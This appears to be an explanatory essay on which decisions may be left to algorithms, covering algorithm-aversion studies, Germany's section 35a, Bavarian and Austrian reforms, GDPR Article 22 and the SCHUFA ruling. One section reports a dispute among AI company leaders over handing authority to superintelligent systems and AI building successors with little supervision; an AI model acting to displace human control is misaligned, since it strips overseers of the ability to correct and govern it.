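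## Surveys and laws on what a machine may decide

Some programs only give advice, such as a drug recommendation that a clinician can ignore, while others make decisions that bind people, such as refusing a family's benefits claim. Researchers have asked people which decisions they would leave to an algorithm, and legislators have limited what authorities and companies may automate. Both often distinguish decisions that seem to have one right answer from those that call for judgement.

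### Trust in algorithms for different tasks

People often prefer a person's judgement even where an algorithm performs better. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) reports four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. It found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as choosing whom to date, than for tasks that seemed to rest on measurable facts.

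This impression is easy to change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* found that people were more likely to click on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice if it presented quantifiable data as the best way to choose a partner. The advertisement made the problem look more structured, although there was still no agreed test of a good partner.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports experiments from the same period that point the other way. People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, even when they were forecasting romantic attraction. The two results are compatible, because a forecast of how much one person will like another is a number that someone can check, and these participants kept the final say.

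How subjective a task seems cannot fully explain why people object to algorithms. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) point out that hundreds of millions of people use music services that recommend songs, yet people are reluctant to let algorithms make medical decisions. If subjectivity were the only reason, people would object more to the song recommendations, because music is a matter of taste and a diagnosis is usually a matter of fact. One likely reason they don't is that a bad song recommendation does little harm. Dietvorst and Bartels also found that people object to algorithms making morally relevant trade-offs because they expect an algorithm to consider only consequences.

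Newer evidence confirms that the task matters but changes the explanation. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI only if they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need for a personalized decision. That would explain the reluctance about AI in medicine, since patients tend to think their own case is special. Most of these studies predate current models, and people may now consider AI more capable at many of the tasks, though their wish for personalized decisions may change less.

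The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults in June 2025 on how large a role AI should play in various tasks. About three quarters wanted it to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and about 70% in searching for fraud in benefit claims. About two thirds wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love.

### The weight managers would give a machine

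In *Human-Machine Collaboration in Managerial Decision Making* (2021), Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues asked managers how much say a machine should have in decisions. Managers became more accepting of the machine's involvement as the human share of the decision rose to about 70%, but raising it further made little difference. One group of managers, however, wanted the machine to have more influence than people. The studies predate today's language models, so the figure may be different now.

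The effect of giving a machine a 30% weight depends on the decision. If a manager expects to sell 100 units and the machine predicts 200, the combined forecast is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. But if they disagree about which of two factory sites to buy, the manager's choice always wins, so the machine's weight has no effect.

Nor does the preferred weight show how accurate the machine is. Suppose that neither forecaster is biased and their errors are unrelated. If the manager's typical error is h and the machine's is m, the most accurate average gives the machine a weight of

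h² / (h² + m²).

The machine should therefore get a weight of 30% only if its typical error is about one and a half times the manager's. If its error is half the manager's, it should get 80%.

A decision can be widely accepted without being legitimate. Even if most residents of a town trust a program to allocate school places, a family that loses its place could reasonably ask for the reasons and a way to object. People who approve of such a program in general may also change their minds when they see the results, as they did in Boston.

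### Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act

Under section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure law, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Administrative acts are binding decisions by an authority in individual cases, such as permits and fee notices.

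An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do once the facts are clear, usually by saying that it "may" act. A margin of appreciation applies earlier, when the authority decides whether the facts meet a condition in the law. Some conditions, such as a candidate's suitability for public office, are so open that courts accept the authority's assessment within limits.

When a German tax return is late enough for a surcharge to be compulsory, the surcharge is normally 0.25% of the tax still owed for each month of delay, with a minimum of 25 euros a month. Someone who owes 20,000 euros and files three months late pays 50 euros a month, or 150 euros in total. The official has nothing to decide, so a program can do the calculation. But the tax office may waive all or part of a claim if collecting it would be unfair in the particular case. If the taxpayer asks for a waiver because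 they were seriously ill, one official might waive the full 150 euros and another only half, and both decisions could be lawful.

A separate provision lets tax offices automate an assessment unless something in the case gives an official reason to look at it. Section 35a draws a stricter distinction, close to the newer definition of a structured problem, because the law leaves only one correct result. People may still dispute whether 0.25% is fair, but Parliament settled that question for the official, much as the points system did for the clerks who allot public housing.

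A decision can be difficult even when it involves no discretion. A benefit may depend on whether two people live as a couple or just share a flat, and a program can get that wrong. The Act therefore requires authorities that use automatic systems to consider relevant facts a person reports that the system would have missed.

Ludwigs and Velling date section 35a to 1 January 2017, when it came in with a reform of tax procedure. It seems likely to survive the current revision of the Act, because the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) does not list it among the changes, which concern matters such as electronic documents and deadlines.

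### Bavaria and Austria relax the limit

German states have their own administrative procedure acts, and on 2 December 2026 Bavaria's parliament dropped its ban on fully automating discretionary decisions. The bill before the Bayerischer Landtag added one sentence that allows fully automated administrative acts without excluding discretionary ones. Until then, an official always had to decide discretionary cases, as Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?* explains. A draft law from Baden-Württemberg (2025) keeps such a ban.

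The Bavarian government expects faster and more consistent decisions. It has not settled exactly where to use the new power, but the Bayerische Staatszeitung lists grants, public procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits as first candidates. The minister responsible, Florian Herrmann, argued that human officials also make decisions that fail in court. Opposition politicians called the law a blank cheque for AI and predicted a flood of lawsuits.

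If 40 traders apply for 30 stalls at a Christmas market, a program could apply the same criteria to all of them, whereas two officials might not. But an authority with discretion must explain its considerations, and a court checks whether they were proper. If nobody can tell why an AI system rejected a trader, the court has little to check. A published points system would solve that problem, but an authority that never departs from it is no longer using its discretion.

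Austria relies more on objections. Its National Council voted on 23 September 2026 to let authorities issue decisions automatically, using fixed rules or AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, notes that a person previously had to approve every decision, and gives fee notices and general grants as the government's examples. Anyone who wants a human to review a decision must object within two weeks. Januschewsky (2026), in *KI-Bescheide in Österreich*, supports the idea of automated notices but criticises making people ask for human review, which used to be the default.

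### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers companies as well as authorities. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

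Many companies buy a score from another firm and then act on it themselves, so it can be unclear which of them made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend.

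The Court's main reason was that people would otherwise have little protection. The bank made the decision but could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, could say that it had decided nothing. The ruling does not set a percentage for "strongly". If a bank refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score effectively determines the outcome. If it refuses 600 after looking at their income and savings, this is much less clear.

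The ruling complicates the division between forecasting a risk and choosing a threshold, which seemed clear for parole. A credit score becomes the decision if the bank applies its threshold without considering anything else.

In February 2025 the Court added a duty to explain. An automated credit check had prevented an Austrian woman from getting a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough.

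The European Commission wants to reword Article 22. Under its proposal, a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, so a bank with enough staff to review small loan applications could still automate those decisions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the present rule as a general ban with exceptions and objects that the proposal would move away from it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, makes the same criticism. The Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating the changes in late May 2026.

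### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

The leaders of several AI companies have argued about the same boundary on a much larger scale. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly defended human control.

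Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He expects automating such tasks to save many lives, but would consider slowing or stopping automation where it threatens jobs or lets AI build its successors with too little supervision. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei compared the issue to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by its original report.

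Amodei's distinction is partly about who sets the aim. A self-driving car finds a way to the destination its passenger has chosen, whereas a government has to decide which aims are worth pursuing. But tasks also involve value judgements. Deciding how much the car should slow down near a school, for example, means weighing the passengers' time against the children's safety.

An AI system that takes on many separate tasks can also end up doing something like governing. If it drafts the budget, assesses benefit claims and plans bus services, elected politicians might have little to do except approve its work. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance and politics without ever formally handing them over.

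The rival positions are closer than they sound, since Altman has also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". All these companies sell products that automate more and more work. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, notes that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control. Amodei's statement also had a commercial context, as it came a week after Anthropic's shares began trading.

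### Structure, stakes and accountability

The German and European rules work differently. In Germany, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows fully automated broadcasting fee notices where there is no discretion or margin of appreciation.

| Decision | Several defensible answers? | Legal or similarly serious effect? | Section 35a | Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a fixed broadcasting fee | No | Yes | Allows automation | Applies |
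| Choice of traders for a full market | Yes | Yes | Rules out full automation | Applies |
| Refusal of a loan | Often | Yes | Does not apply | Applies |
| Suggestion of a film | Yes | No | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Section 35a depends on how structured a decision is, regardless of the stakes. An authority can automate a large bill if the law fixes the amount, but not a small benefit that it has discretion to grant or refuse. Article 22 depends mainly on the stakes. It covers a loan refusal whether the bank used one clear rule or weighed ten factors, but does not cover film suggestions, even though matters of taste have no right answer.

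Neither rule depends on accuracy. Section 35a would rule out a program even if it chose market traders better than any official. Such a limit makes more sense as a way to keep somebody answerable for the choice. The same concern explains why Bavaria kept the courts open to people who disagree with a decision, and why the Court of Justice would not let SCHUFA and the bank each hold the other responsible.

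Accountability after a decision depends on people objecting when the decision is wrong. Suppose an Austrian authority sends out 1,000 automated notices, 50 of them are wrong, and half of the people who receive a wrong notice object within the two-week deadline. Even if officials correct those 25 notices, the other 25 remain in force, and the people who missed the deadline may well be those who found the notice hardest to understand.
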